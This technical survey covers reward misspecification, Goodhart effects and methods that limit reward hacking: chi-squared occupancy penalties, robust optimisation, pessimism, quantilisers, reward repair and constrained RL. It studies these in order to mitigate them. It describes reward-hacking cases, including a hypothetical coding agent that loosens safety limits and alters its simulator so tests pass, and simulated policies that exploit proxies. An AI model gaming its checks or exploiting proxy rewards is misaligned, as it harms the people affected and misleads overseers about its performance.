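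In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one reviewer wrote that the results depend heavily on the assumptions of strict increase, and that the main theorem comes close to restating its own condition. The assumption about resources is the easier one to doubt, because it implies that lowering well-being always allows more engagement. If unhappy users leave the platform, maximising engagement can require keeping them reasonably content, even though the recommender's proxy omits well-being.

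### The terms of the information bound

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, put a lower bound on the information a designer must supply to make an objective safe. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, not how the agent brought them about. For a coding agent, an outcome is the whole future record of prompts, data and logs.

The designer fixes a proxy reward before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns exactly how likely each outcome is under each policy, and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. True rewards lie between −1 and 1. The bound uses four further ideas:

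- An **uninformed policy** contains no information about the environment or the true reward. A robot controlled by a randomly initialised neural network would probably just fall over. V₀ is the expected true reward of the best such policy.
- An **uninformed reward** contains no information about either, but the agent optimises it with full knowledge of the environment. A very capable robot might rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary objective. For the best such reward, the true reward has mean V̄ and standard deviation σ̄.
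- The **safety threshold** V† is a level that the analyst chooses between b = V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀. Marklund and colleagues call any performance below V† catastrophic.
- The **attainability** of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment can produce it, averaged over possible environments. Let p be the attainability of the most attainable outcome.

They assume that V₀ is well above V̄, so random behaviour is much safer than competent pursuit of a random goal. Suppose a coding agent at an electricity company must reduce outages and pass tests in a simulator. An incompetent agent would struggle to get any change accepted. A competent one could reduce outages by loosening the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, and alter the simulator so the tests still pass. This would risk a severe blackout.

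Mutual information, written I, measures in bits how much one random quantity reveals about another on average. If the designer conveys the objective in a message of fixed length, the message must have at least I(r\*; r̂) bits, where r\* is the true reward and r̂ the proxy. The theorem states that if the agent's expected true reward reaches V†, then

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × KL(Bern(V†) ‖ Bern(b))

Bern(x) is the distribution of an event that happens with probability x, and the logarithms are to base 2. The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are drawn independently from one distribution and are unrelated to which outcomes the agent can attain.

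### Why the bound holds

A simple case has a short proof. Each outcome is safe (true reward 1) with probability b and otherwise unsafe (true reward 0). Each is attainable with probability p, independently of whether it is safe, and L = 1/p is a whole number. The agent picks the attainable outcome with the highest proxy reward.

1. Sort the outcomes at random into L groups, choose one group at random, and let its members be the attainable outcomes. Each outcome is still attainable with probability 1/L, so this is the same problem.
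2. Call the outcome with the highest proxy reward in each group its favourite. The agent gets the favourite of the chosen group. The designer did not know which group that would be, so the agent's expected true reward is the average, over all L groups, of the probability that the favourite is safe.
3. A favourite chosen without information is safe with probability b. To make it safe with a higher probability v, the proxy must contain at least KL(Bern(v) ‖ Bern(b)) bits about the rewards in that group.
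4. Rewards in different groups are independent, so the bits add up. KL divergence is convex, so for a given average the total is smallest when v is the same in every group. An average of at least V† therefore needs at least L × KL(Bern(V†) ‖ Bern(b)) bits.

The general theorem adds σ̄/2 to the baseline to allow for negative rewards.

The factor 1/p reflects the extra information needed to plan for outcomes that may be impossible. In the three-answer example, naming the best answer takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits if each is equally likely to be best. If the best answer might be unavailable, the designer has to convey the whole ranking, which takes log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits.

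### How large the bound is

With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline b of 0.01, the KL factor is

0.5 log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.99) = 2.33 bits

If attainability is one in a million, the bound is 2.33 million bits, or 0.29 megabytes. This is not prohibitive. A reward model with 70 billion 16-bit parameters could store almost half a million times as much. Each human comparison supplies at most one bit, so a designer using only comparisons would need at least 2.3 million of them, but a designer can also use written text.

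| Baseline b | Attainability p | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.29 megabytes |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 megabytes |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.29 gigabytes |
| 0.01 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 1 terabyte |
| 2^(−16 trillion) | 10⁻⁶ | 1 million terabytes |

Marklund and colleagues conclude that a safe objective would require a prohibitive amount of information. They suggest that specifying a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a sufficient contingency plan might list millions or billions of outcomes. The total would then be millions or billions of terabytes.

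The first part of this estimate is open to question. By the paper's own analysis, the KL factor is roughly V† times the number of bits needed to identify *some* safe outcome, which can be far fewer than the number needed to describe one in full. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, identifying a safe one takes about seven bits, however long its full description is. A KL factor of one terabyte requires the extremely small baseline in the last row of the table. That might be reasonable if the possible outcomes include every conceivable string of observations, since almost all such strings are noise. But the baseline includes half the standard deviation σ̄, so for it to be that small, optimising a random objective would have to give a true reward of almost exactly zero nearly every time.

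With a less extreme baseline, the conclusion depends on attainability. An exact record of years of prompts and logs is very unlikely to be attainable, but records that differ by one character are almost equally good or bad.

### Rewards that are not independent

If rewards are independent, knowing that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about the next, so a designer would have to supply information about each outcome separately instead of stating a general rule. Real preferences have more structure. If the true reward were a weighted sum of 1,000 known features, with 32 bits for each weight, then 32,000 bits would specify it exactly, however rarely any single outcome was attainable. Human values may well be more complicated, but their complexity would still limit the number of bits needed, regardless of attainability.

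A second theorem partly relaxes the assumption by grouping outcomes into cells. Outcomes in the same cell have equal rewards, and rewards are independent between cells. The bound keeps its form, but p is now the attainability of the most attainable cell. An agent can reach a cell through any outcome in it, so p may be much larger and the bound much smaller.

Marklund and colleagues argue that p could stay just as small. They consider an environment without randomness in which either all the outcomes in a cell are attainable or none are, so a cell is no more likely to be attainable than a single outcome. This is a strong assumption. If a cell instead had 1,000 outcomes, each attainable independently with probability one in a million, the cell would be attainable with probability about one in a thousand. With the earlier threshold and baseline, the bound would then fall from 2.33 million bits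 to about 2,330. Even this version allows no learning across cells. Marklund and colleagues leave other forms of generalisation to future work.

The bound also holds only if the true reward is unrelated to which outcomes are attainable. If most outcomes an agent can bring about resemble the present world, and people are fairly content with such outcomes, a random attainable outcome is safer than a random conceivable one.

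The agent in the theorem knows its environment perfectly and finds the exact optimum. No real system does either, and the theorem does not establish how close to this ideal a system must be to become dangerous. Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, praised Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model for formalising several important ideas, but argued that maximising expected utility in the real world is not a good model of AI systems by default. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that developers often stop training early and deploy a system with fixed parameters, which does not explicitly optimise an objective while in use. Such a system might still behave as if it did, and they leave open the question of when it would be safe.

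### Limited optimisation

An agent with a poor proxy can still do better than an uninformed policy if it optimises weakly. Marklund and colleagues start from an even mixture of the best uninformed policies and let the agent maximise λ times the expected proxy reward, minus the KL divergence from that mixture, which is the form of the RLHF objective with λ = 1/β. They prove that for any K > 0, however small, there is a proxy with at most K bits of information about the true reward and a positive λ for which the agent's expected true reward exceeds V₀. The result requires that the best uninformed policies have some chance of differing in true value, because otherwise the agent gains nothing by choosing among them.

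The proof uses the proxy r̂ = ηr\* + noise, where η is a small positive number and the noise is independent of the true reward. By the covariance formula in the previous section, the true reward initially rises at a rate of η times its variance across policies, since the noise contributes nothing on average. In the three-answer example, the variance under the base policy is 0.55, so with η = 0.1 the true reward initially rises at an average rate of 0.055 per unit of λ.

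This theorem shows that one specially constructed proxy works, so a developer cannot apply it to just any available proxy. A proxy whose errors favour bad outcomes may lower the true reward from the first step. The theorem also does not give the size of the gain or the value of λ at which to stop.

### Updating the objective during use

Marklund and colleagues also propose that agents keep learning preferences after deployment. An agent could receive feedback from a designer watching it act, ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and infer preferences from its surroundings. They prove nothing about this proposal, but their simple case suggests why it might help. Once the designer knows which outcomes are attainable, only one of the million groups matters. With b = 0.01, the designer can go through that group and send the position of the first safe outcome, which takes eight or nine bits on average.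 Specifying the proxy in advance takes at least 2.33 million bits. The shorter message works only if the designer can recognise a safe outcome before the agent brings it about.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that true utility keeps improving if the designer updates the proxy at regular intervals to contain the attributes that currently give the most utility per unit of resources. This holds if the optimiser wastes nothing and moves slowly enough between updates, and the improvement lasts until the attributes that matter most by this measure all matter equally. In the recommender example, the designer would start with engagement as the proxy and stop at E = W = 2. A designer who first checked at E = 6 would find that utility had already fallen to 5.98. If the optimiser may waste resources, the best worst-case strategy is to switch it off immediately.

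A NeurIPS reviewer objected that choosing the right attributes requires knowing the true utility function, which the designer could then use as the objective. The objection is weaker if the designer can tell which attributes matter most in the current situation but can't write down their value in every other situation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the method fails if the system can interfere with the updates.

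They also study an optimiser that must hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain on the proxy is a real gain. The same reviewer gave the example of a growing tree whose height the proxy omits. The optimiser would have to keep cutting the tree back to the same height.

### Systems that do not reach their stated objective

Both models assume an optimiser that fully achieves its proxy. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that no trained system does. Their "objective satisfaction assumption" is the belief that training produces a model with the lowest possible loss on the data it will meet in use. A standard decomposition splits the shortfall into three parts:

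- *Approximation error* is the gap between the best possible function and the best one that the chosen kind of model can represent.
- *Estimation error* is the further loss from choosing the model that fits a finite training set best, rather than the one that would do best in use.
- *Optimisation error* is the difference between that best-fitting model and the one that the training algorithm actually finds.

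Estimation error can also change what the system learns to pursue. A vision model trained on photographs of insects among leaves may learn to treat foliage as a sign of an insect. The objective of labelling images correctly is fine, but the training data does not separate the insects from their background.

Maier and colleagues state that all three errors are at least zero, but optimisation error can be negative by their own definition. Suppose the lowest possible loss in use is 0.10 and the best model of the chosen kind achieves 0.12. The model that best fits the training data might have a loss of 0.20 in use, and a model whose training stopped early might have 0.15. The errors are then 0.02, 0.08 and, for optimisation, −0.05. The total shortfall of 0.05 is still positive, so the conclusion that trained systems miss their objective still holds. But even a shortfall of one part in a billion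 would violate the assumption, so the violation is not evidence that the resulting harm is large.

Maier and colleagues combine this with the tail theorems on Goodhart's law to argue that the risk is large. Developers cannot write down the true goal, so they cannot know the tail of the proxy's error or predict when further optimisation becomes harmful. Maier and colleagues therefore call for a limit on the optimisation of general-purpose AI, either by stopping training early with a safety margin or by restricting what the model can represent. They do not say how to calculate the limit. The stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues would need a bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, which is the kind of information Maier and colleagues say developers lack.

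## Optimisation methods that limit the damage from a wrong reward

Several methods calculate the kind of limit on optimisation that Maier and colleagues call for. Depending on the method, the developer must know or assume in advance how closely the proxy tracks the true reward, which true rewards are plausible, how uncertain the fitted reward is, or how safe the base policy is. None of the methods needs a description of the harm itself, which the developer would need to set a separate limit on that harm.

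### A penalty on chi-squared divergence

Designers usually choose a proxy because it tracks what they want in ordinary behaviour. In a traffic simulator, for example, a high average speed goes with short journeys as long as everyone drives normally. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as **ρ-correlated** if it has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward over the state-action pairs that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This can happen because the proxy may be very wrong about behaviour that is rare under the base policy. Automated cars trained to maximise average speed in the simulator blocked an on-ramp, which kept highway traffic flowing freely while the drivers behind them waited indefinitely.

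To find how much true reward a policy π can lose by moving away from the base policy π₀, we standardise the proxy and true rewards by subtracting their averages under π₀ and dividing by their standard deviations there. We write x for the standardised proxy, z for the standardised true reward, and e for x − ρz.

1. Under the base policy, e averages zero and has variance 1 + ρ² − 2ρ² = 1 − ρ².
2. Under π, the average of e is Σ (π − π₀)e, which equals Σ [√π₀ e] × [(π − π₀)/√π₀].
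3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most √(1 − ρ²) × √χ²(π‖π₀).
4. The average of e under π is also the gain in x minus ρ times the gain in z.

Rearranging gives

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) χ²(π‖π₀))]

with each gain in standard deviations. For a task with many steps, π and π₀ stand for the two occupancy measures, scaled to sum to one.

In the three-answer example, ρ is about 0.43. The best KL-penalised policy, at β = 1.4, has a proxy gain of 0.34 standard deviations and a chi-squared divergence of 0.12. The bound guarantees a rise in true reward of about 0.05, and the actual rise is 0.06. Always choosing the harmful answer, C, raises the proxy by 2.7 standard deviations, but the chi-squared divergence is then 99 and the penalty is 9.0.

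Since the developer can calculate everything on the right-hand side except ρ, Laidlaw and colleagues propose to maximise

J(π, proxy) − λ √χ²(π‖π₀), with λ = σ √(1 − ρ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy. In the example this gives A 96.6% of the time, C 3.4% and B never, for a true reward of 0.80. No KL penalty does better than 0.61, because one weak enough to eliminate B also lets C take over. Under chi-squared, eliminating B adds 0.39 to the divergence. Raising C from 1% to 3.4% adds only 0.06, but raising it to 30% would add 8.4.

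The chi-squared divergence cannot be computed directly for an agent that acts over many steps. The algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), estimates it with a discriminator, a second neural network that learns to tell the current policy's state-action pairs from the base policy's. The discriminator's output estimates the log ratio of the two policies' occupancy measures. ORPO subtracts from the proxy reward a penalty that grows with this ratio, updates the policy, and then retrains the discriminator.

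RLHF normally penalises changes in action probabilities instead, which can miss a gradual drift. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step chose actions close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can give a bound like theirs. If a chatbot's whole answer counts as one action, the two kinds of penalty are the same.

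The penalties were tested in five settings. The proxy in the pandemic simulator omitted the political damage from lockdowns, and the one in the glucose simulator favoured spending less on insulin. In a small grid world, a robot got extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes looked watered. For the chatbot, a small reward model was the proxy and a larger one served as the true reward. The table gives median true reward over five training runs.

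| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL, actions | Chi-squared, occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Without a penalty, the policy did far worse than the base policy in every setting. The case for chi-squared over KL is weaker than it appears from the table. Much of the improvement in the glucose simulator comes from penalising occupancy, and a KL penalty on occupancy reached −48.9 there. In the chatbot test, the difference between the chi-squared and KL results was smaller than the spread between KL runs. The researchers also chose the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a developer without access to the true reward could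 not do.

The guarantee can also be too conservative to be useful. For every ρ between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some policy improves on the base policy under both rewards, but the bound is zero or negative for every policy. If the base policy never takes some action, the divergence is infinite for any policy that does, so the method cannot guarantee that new behaviour is an improvement.

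In 2024, Huang and colleagues proposed χPO, a related change to direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO treats β log(π/π₀) as an answer's implied reward, up to a constant, and χPO uses β[π/π₀ + log(π/π₀)] instead. To become ten times as likely, an answer then needs an implied reward 11.3β above that of an answer whose probability stays the same, compared with 2.3β in DPO. They prove that χPO's regret against a good policy depends on how well the comparisons cover that policy, not on how well the comparisons cover other policies. Their work is mainly theoretical.

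### Optimising for the worst plausible reward

A developer who does not know the true reward may still be able to describe a set of rewards that contains it. Robust optimisation chooses the policy with the best worst case over that set:

max over π of min over r in the set of J(π, r)

If the true reward is in the set, the policy earns at least this value.

A larger set is more likely to contain the true reward, but the resulting policy is less useful. If the set contains only the proxy, the three-answer chatbot always gives C. If the developer adds the true reward, it always gives A, the sound answer, which scores 1 under both. The developer might also add a third reward of −1 for A, 0 for B and −5 for C, in case any real answer to this question does harm. The chatbot would then always give B, the evasive answer, which has a guaranteed value of zero.

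Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use the set of all rewards that have correlation ρ with the proxy under the base policy. They also fix the mean and standard deviation of these rewards, which does not affect which policy is best. The inner minimum has an exact formula. Every standardised reward in the set equals ρx + √(1 − ρ²)w, where w has mean zero and variance one under the base policy and is uncorrelated with the proxy x. The relative change in probabilities, π/π₀ − 1, has mean square χ² under the base policy. The proxy accounts for E_π[x]² of this, and the worst w lines up against the rest. The worst-case gain, in standard deviations of the true reward, is therefore

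ρ E_π[x] − √(1 − ρ²) √(χ²(π‖π₀) − E_π[x]²)

Because this is the exact minimum over the set, it is at least as high as Laidlaw and colleagues' bound. At β = 1.4 it equals the actual gain of 0.06. With three answers, only two rewards have the required mean, spread and correlation. One is the true reward, and the other gives 0.57 to A, 0.33 to B and 7.8 to C. The policy with the best worst case gives A 96.8% of the time and C 3.2%, and earns 0.81 under either reward. It sometimes gives C because, as far as the developer knows, C might be excellent.

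This method and the chi-squared penalty both need a value for ρ. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating it by having people score a sample of the base policy's behaviour, with a standard confidence interval to allow for sampling error. This can fail badly when the exploit is rare. If the chatbot's developer checks 50 base answers, there is a 60% chance that none of them is C. In that case the estimated correlation is 1 and the standard interval has zero width, because the proxy and the true reward agree perfectly on A and B. With ρ = 1 both penalties vanish, and the optimised policy always gives C. The robust method's policy is the same for every assumed ρ up to about 0.98, so even a large error within that range would not have changed it.

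Their experiments used the same five settings. On true reward, the robust policy beat ORPO in the pandemic and glucose simulators and lost to it in the other three. Its advantage was in the worst case. In the glucose simulator, with an assumed ρ of 0.9, the worst-case score was −1.7 for the robust policy and −255 for ORPO. Such gaps may come partly from the discriminator, which Liu and colleagues trained much more thoroughly. This raised training time in that simulator from about 7 hours to 37.

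The base policy has a worst-case score of zero by definition, so an exact solution could not score below zero. The robust policies chosen for the traffic, pandemic, glucose and grid-world tests all had negative scores, so training did not find the theoretical optimum and these policies are not guaranteed to improve on the base policy. They also needed different values of ρ to improve on its true reward, as the following results show.

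| Setting | Base policy | Best result | Worst result | Assumed ρ that beat the base policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −733 | −1,428 | 0.3 and 0.4 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −11.0 | −19.3 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −33.3 | −169.3 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Grid world | 5.96 | 8.24 | 0.13 | 0.2 to 0.6 |

No single value of ρ worked in all four. Liu and colleagues chose the ρ with the best worst-case score, which can be calculated without the true reward. But raising the assumed ρ usually improves that score even when the policy stays the same, so this method tends to favour high values.

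A developer can shrink the set of possible true rewards by using other knowledge about them. In a second version of the method, the reward must be a weighted sum of known features with no negative weights. In the pandemic simulator, this version achieved a true reward of −9.9, the highest of the methods compared. Its worst-case weights also show which features a policy is most likely to exploit. However, this version's worst-case performance declined when the true reward depended on features the developer had not listed.

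### Pessimism about uncertain rewards

Pessimistic methods reduce the score of any answer whose reward is uncertain. Suppose each fitted reward r̂(y) has an error bar u(y) wide enough to include the true reward r\*(y). The pessimistic policy π̂ maximises the average of r̂ − u, a lower confidence bound on the true reward. For any other policy π,

J(π̂, r\*) ≥ E_π̂[r̂ − u] ≥ E_π[r̂ − u] ≥ J(π, r\*) − 2E_π[u]

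The first and last steps use the error bars, and the middle one holds because π̂ maximises the lower bound. Taking π to be the best policy shows that regret is at most twice the average uncertainty about the best policy's answers. This bound does not depend on the uncertainty about other answers, a guarantee that ordinary maximisation of r̂ lacks.

In the three-answer example with 1,000 comparisons, people prefer C to A 73% of the time, and the fitted reward puts C one point above A with a standard error of 0.56. If the developer fixes A's reward at 1 and subtracts two standard errors from the other answers' rewards, C's reward falls from 2 to 0.88 and the policy chooses A. With 4,000 comparisons, the standard error is 0.28, C's reward falls only to 1.44, and the policy chooses C. This pessimism led to the right choice at first only because there was little data, since the standard error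 accounts for sampling error but not for the raters' mistaken preference for C.

A system can apply the same rule without any training. In best-of-N selection, it draws N answers from the base policy and returns the one with the highest score. If the score is the proxy, the system returns C whenever C is among the N answers. This happens 9.6% of the time when N is 10 and 63% when N is 100, so the average true reward falls from 0.43 to −2.8. If the scores are instead the lower bounds from 1,000 comparisons, best-of-10 returns A more than 99.9% of the time.

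Exact error bars are not available for a large neural network, so developers often train several reward models that differ in their random starting values or the order of the data, and treat disagreement between them as uncertainty. Suppose five models score an answer unlike any in the data at 5, 4, 2, 0 and −1. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is about 2.5, so subtracting one standard deviation gives a lower bound of about −0.5. If the scores were 2.2, 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8, the mean would be the same but the lower bound would be 1.84.

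The error of model k on answer y can be written as b(y) + ε_k(y), where b is the error that all the models share. Disagreement between the models measures only the spread of the ε_k, and averaging more models shrinks only the ε_k term. A shared error can come from raters who find C persuasive, from building every reward model on the same pretrained model, or from features that fail to distinguish a correct answer from a confident wrong one. In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, because the models tend to make similar errors.

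Liu and colleagues' chatbot test included an ensemble of five reward models that all started from the same pretrained model with 70 million parameters. Optimising for the average score raised the true reward from 15.97 to 16.12, while ORPO reached 16.51 and the robust method 16.32. Since the ensemble used the average and not a lower bound, this tests averaging more than pessimism.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) gives a reward less weight where value estimates or human annotators disagree strongly. The preprint reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents than its baselines in tests on grid worlds and simulated robots. It also proves that learning under the discounted reward converges to a unique solution, but not that this solution is safe.

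The method assumes that the expected error in the proxy is no larger than some increasing function of the two kinds of disagreement. This assumption excludes large errors on which everyone agrees. The experiments are also weak evidence about human raters, because Singha simulated the annotators and the framework treats their scores as noisy readings of the proxy. If the scores are such readings, averaging enough of them would recover the proxy, including its errors.

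### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 that an AI system should choose at random among fairly good options instead of taking the one that scores highest. A **quantiliser** ranks options by proxy reward, takes them from the top until their probabilities under a base policy add up to a chosen fraction q, and samples from that group in proportion to those probabilities.

No answer's probability can then exceed 1/q times its base probability. If h(y) is any harm that is never negative,

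Σ π(y)h(y) ≤ (1/q) Σ π₀(y)h(y)

so expected harm is at most 1/q times its base level. The developer does not need to know what the harm is or how it relates to the proxy. Among all policies that obey the same cap on every answer, the quantiliser also has the highest expected proxy reward.

In the three-answer example, setting q to 0.5 selects all of C's 1% and 49 percentage points of A's share. Dividing by 0.5 gives C 2% and A 98%.

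| q | A | B | C | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base policy) | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| 0.61 | 0.984 | 0 | 0.016 | 1.02 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.02 | 1.02 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | −5.00 |

The best setting, 0.61, removes B and raises the probability of C as little as possible. If giving C counts as 5 units of harm, the base policy's expected harm is 0.05. At q = 0.5 the bound is 0.10, and the actual harm equals the bound because the proxy ranks C highest.

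Quantilisers are easy to implement approximately. To use q = 0.1, a developer can draw 100 answers from the base policy, keep the ten with the highest proxy reward and return one of them at random. Best-of-N selection has a similar guarantee. It returns any given answer with at most N times that answer's base probability, because the answer must first appear in the sample. This is why best-of-10 and a quantiliser with q = 0.1 return C at nearly the same rate in the example.

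The guarantee depends on how safe the base policy is. If the base policy causes a disaster once in a million answers, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 may cause one as often as once in 10,000. The developer needs to know that the base rate would still be acceptable if multiplied by 100, but very rare harms are hard to measure.

Long tasks are even harder. If a system quantilises each of ten steps separately with q = 0.5, a particular sequence of actions can become 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely as under the base policy. Quantilising over whole plans keeps this factor at 1/q, but good plans may be rare. If each of the ten steps is sound with probability 0.6 under the base policy, only about 0.6% of base plans are sound throughout. Choosing only from these requires q to be about 0.006, which allows harm to rise 165-fold.

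### Repairing the proxy with feedback

A developer can also use optimisation to find the proxy's errors and then ask people to correct them. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the developer's proxy and learn a correction g, so that the working reward is the proxy plus g. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, repeats four steps:

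1. Train a policy for the current working reward.
2. Pair examples of its behaviour with examples from a reference policy, such as an existing system.
3. Ask which example in each pair is better.
4. Refit g to all the answers so far.

A set of preferences can usually be matched either by raising the better example's reward or by lowering the worse one's. The researchers expect most harmful errors in a proxy to be overestimates, so their loss function favours lowering the worse one. It adds two penalties to the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The first keeps g near zero on pairs that the original proxy ranks correctly. The second keeps g near zero on the better example in pairs that the proxy ranks wrongly. Both penalties fade over time so later data can correct underestimates too.

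In the three-answer example, the first policy always gives C, and step 2 compares C mostly with A and B. If people recognise the harm, C loses almost every time and g lowers its reward. Once the correction exceeds one point, A has the highest working reward and the trained policy changes to A. The correction does not have to remove the proxy's full seven-point error on C.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method in the traffic, pandemic, glucose and grid-world simulators. Within the available number of comparisons, it matched or outperformed every alternative, even when the reference policy was random. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch and applying the best of Laidlaw and colleagues' divergence penalties to the uncorrected proxy. But in the glucose simulator, optimising the repaired reward for longer than during the repair eventually made the policy worse.

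The tests generated preferences from the true reward using the Bradley-Terry model, so the simulated raters made random mistakes but no systematic ones. The theory also only partly covers the tested method. One theorem bounds total regret over T rounds by a multiple of √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, but it assumes that returns are linear in known features and applies to a version of the method that explores more widely. Another theorem covers the simpler exploration used in the tests and shows that once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. That proof requires noiseless preferences based on how far each example falls short of optimal behaviour, which the researchers call a strong assumption for their experiments.

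Repair needs people who can recognise bad behaviour when they see it, instead of advance knowledge of ρ or of a plausible set of rewards. Each round also produces a policy that exploits the remaining errors in the working reward, and someone has to let that policy act to judge the result. In a simulator this takes only computing time, but with real patients or traffic the developer would need some other protection during the repair.

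## Training under explicit constraints

A developer who can describe a harm well enough to score answers for it can limit that harm directly, by defining a cost function for it and training the policy to stay within a set budget.

### Why a limit differs from a fixed penalty

Suppose the developer of the three-answer chatbot can recognise the harmful answer, C, and subtracts a fixed penalty of 0.86 from C's proxy reward. At β = 0.5, the best policy then gives C 2% of the time. If a retrained reward model later scores C at 3 instead of 2, the best policy under the same penalty gives C 13% of the time. If the developer had instead constrained C to at most 2%, training would raise the penalty to 1.86 and keep C at 2%.

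When harm is penalised with a fixed weight, the amount that results depends on how much reward the harm brings. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, point out that there is no straightforward relation between the penalty weights and the costs of the final policy. Choosing the weights means writing a single reward that balances every requirement, which brings back the problem of specification. Setting an explicit limit on the harm is often much simpler.

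### Constrained MDPs and the Lagrangian

A **constrained MDP** is an MDP in which the agent maximises expected reward while keeping one or more expected costs within set budgets. With one cost c and budget d, the problem is to maximise J(π, r) subject to J(π, c) ≤ d. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999), the standard treatment, gives examples such as minimising delay while limiting losses, and treats the problem as the linear programme in occupancy measures described earlier.

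Linear programmes of this kind are far too large to solve for a language model. Developers use the **Lagrangian** instead, which moves the constraint into the objective:

L(π, λ) = J(π, r) − λ [J(π, c) − d]

The Lagrange multiplier λ is at least zero and acts as a price on cost. For a chatbot, the objective also contains the usual KL penalty, β KL(π‖π₀). For any fixed λ, the best policy is then the familiar one with r replaced by r − λc:

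π(y) = π₀(y) exp[(r(y) − λc(y))/β] / Z(λ)

In the three-answer example, let the cost c be 1 for C and 0 for the other answers, so that expected cost is the probability of C, and set the budget at 0.02. At β = 0.5, the weights of A, B and C before the constraint are 4.433, 0.390 and 0.546. To bring the probability of C down to 2%, its weight must fall to 0.098, so exp(−2λ) = 0.18 and λ is about 0.86.

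| | A | B | C | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.826 | 0.073 | 0.102 | 0.32 |
| C at most 2% | 0.901 | 0.079 | 0.020 | 0.80 |

The true reward is 0.80, compared with 0.61 for the best KL penalty alone. To achieve this, the developer had to supply new information, since the cost function identifies C, which the proxy does not.

### When the right price exists

Let D(λ) be the highest value of L(π, λ) over all policies. D(λ) is never below the best constrained value, because any policy that satisfies the constraint makes the bracket zero or negative. The **duality gap** is the difference between the lowest value of D and the best constrained value. If the gap is zero, the constrained optimum also maximises the Lagrangian for some multiplier λ\*. In the example both values are 0.814, so the gap is zero.

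Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is zero for any constrained MDP with bounded rewards in which some policy meets every constraint with room to spare, a requirement known as Slater's condition. This is not obvious, because expected return is not a concave function of the policy. The proof uses occupancy measures:

1. Let P(d) be the best achievable reward with budget d. Take the best policies for two budgets, d₁ and d₂, and average their occupancy measures.
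2. The set of occupancy measures is convex, so some policy has this average.
3. Reward and cost are linear in occupancy, so that policy earns the average of P(d₁) and P(d₂) and spends the average of the two budgets. P at the average budget is therefore at least this high, which makes P concave.
4. A concave curve has a straight line that touches it from above at any interior point. The slope of the line is λ\*.

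The multiplier therefore measures how sensitive the maximum achievable objective is to the limit. At λ\* = 0.86, relaxing the cap on C by one percentage point would raise the objective by at most 0.0086. That gain is in proxy reward (less the KL penalty), so we can't tell from it whether relaxing the cap is a good idea.

A gap can arise if the developer cannot mix policies. Suppose there is no KL penalty, the chatbot must always give the same answer, and the cap on C is 50%. The best permitted policy is always to give A, for a proxy reward of 1, but D never falls below 1.5. A chatbot that could choose between A and C with equal probability would achieve 1.5. Uncertainty about the environment can also create a gap. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability is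 known only to lie between two values, and the gap disappears when those values are equal.

Neural networks can represent only some policies. Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can match any policy to within ε in every state, the error in its occupancy measure is at most ε/(1 − γ), and that a good enough network can make the loss from parametrisation as small as desired. At a discount factor of 0.99, the bound allows an error of up to 100ε. *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* (2025) derives a related bound on the gap for language models. None of these results guarantees that training will find the right policy or the right Lagrange multiplier.

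### The primal-dual loop

Primal-dual training looks for the policy and λ together, by repeating three steps:

1. Improve the policy for reward minus λ times cost.
2. Sample answers from the new policy and estimate their average cost.
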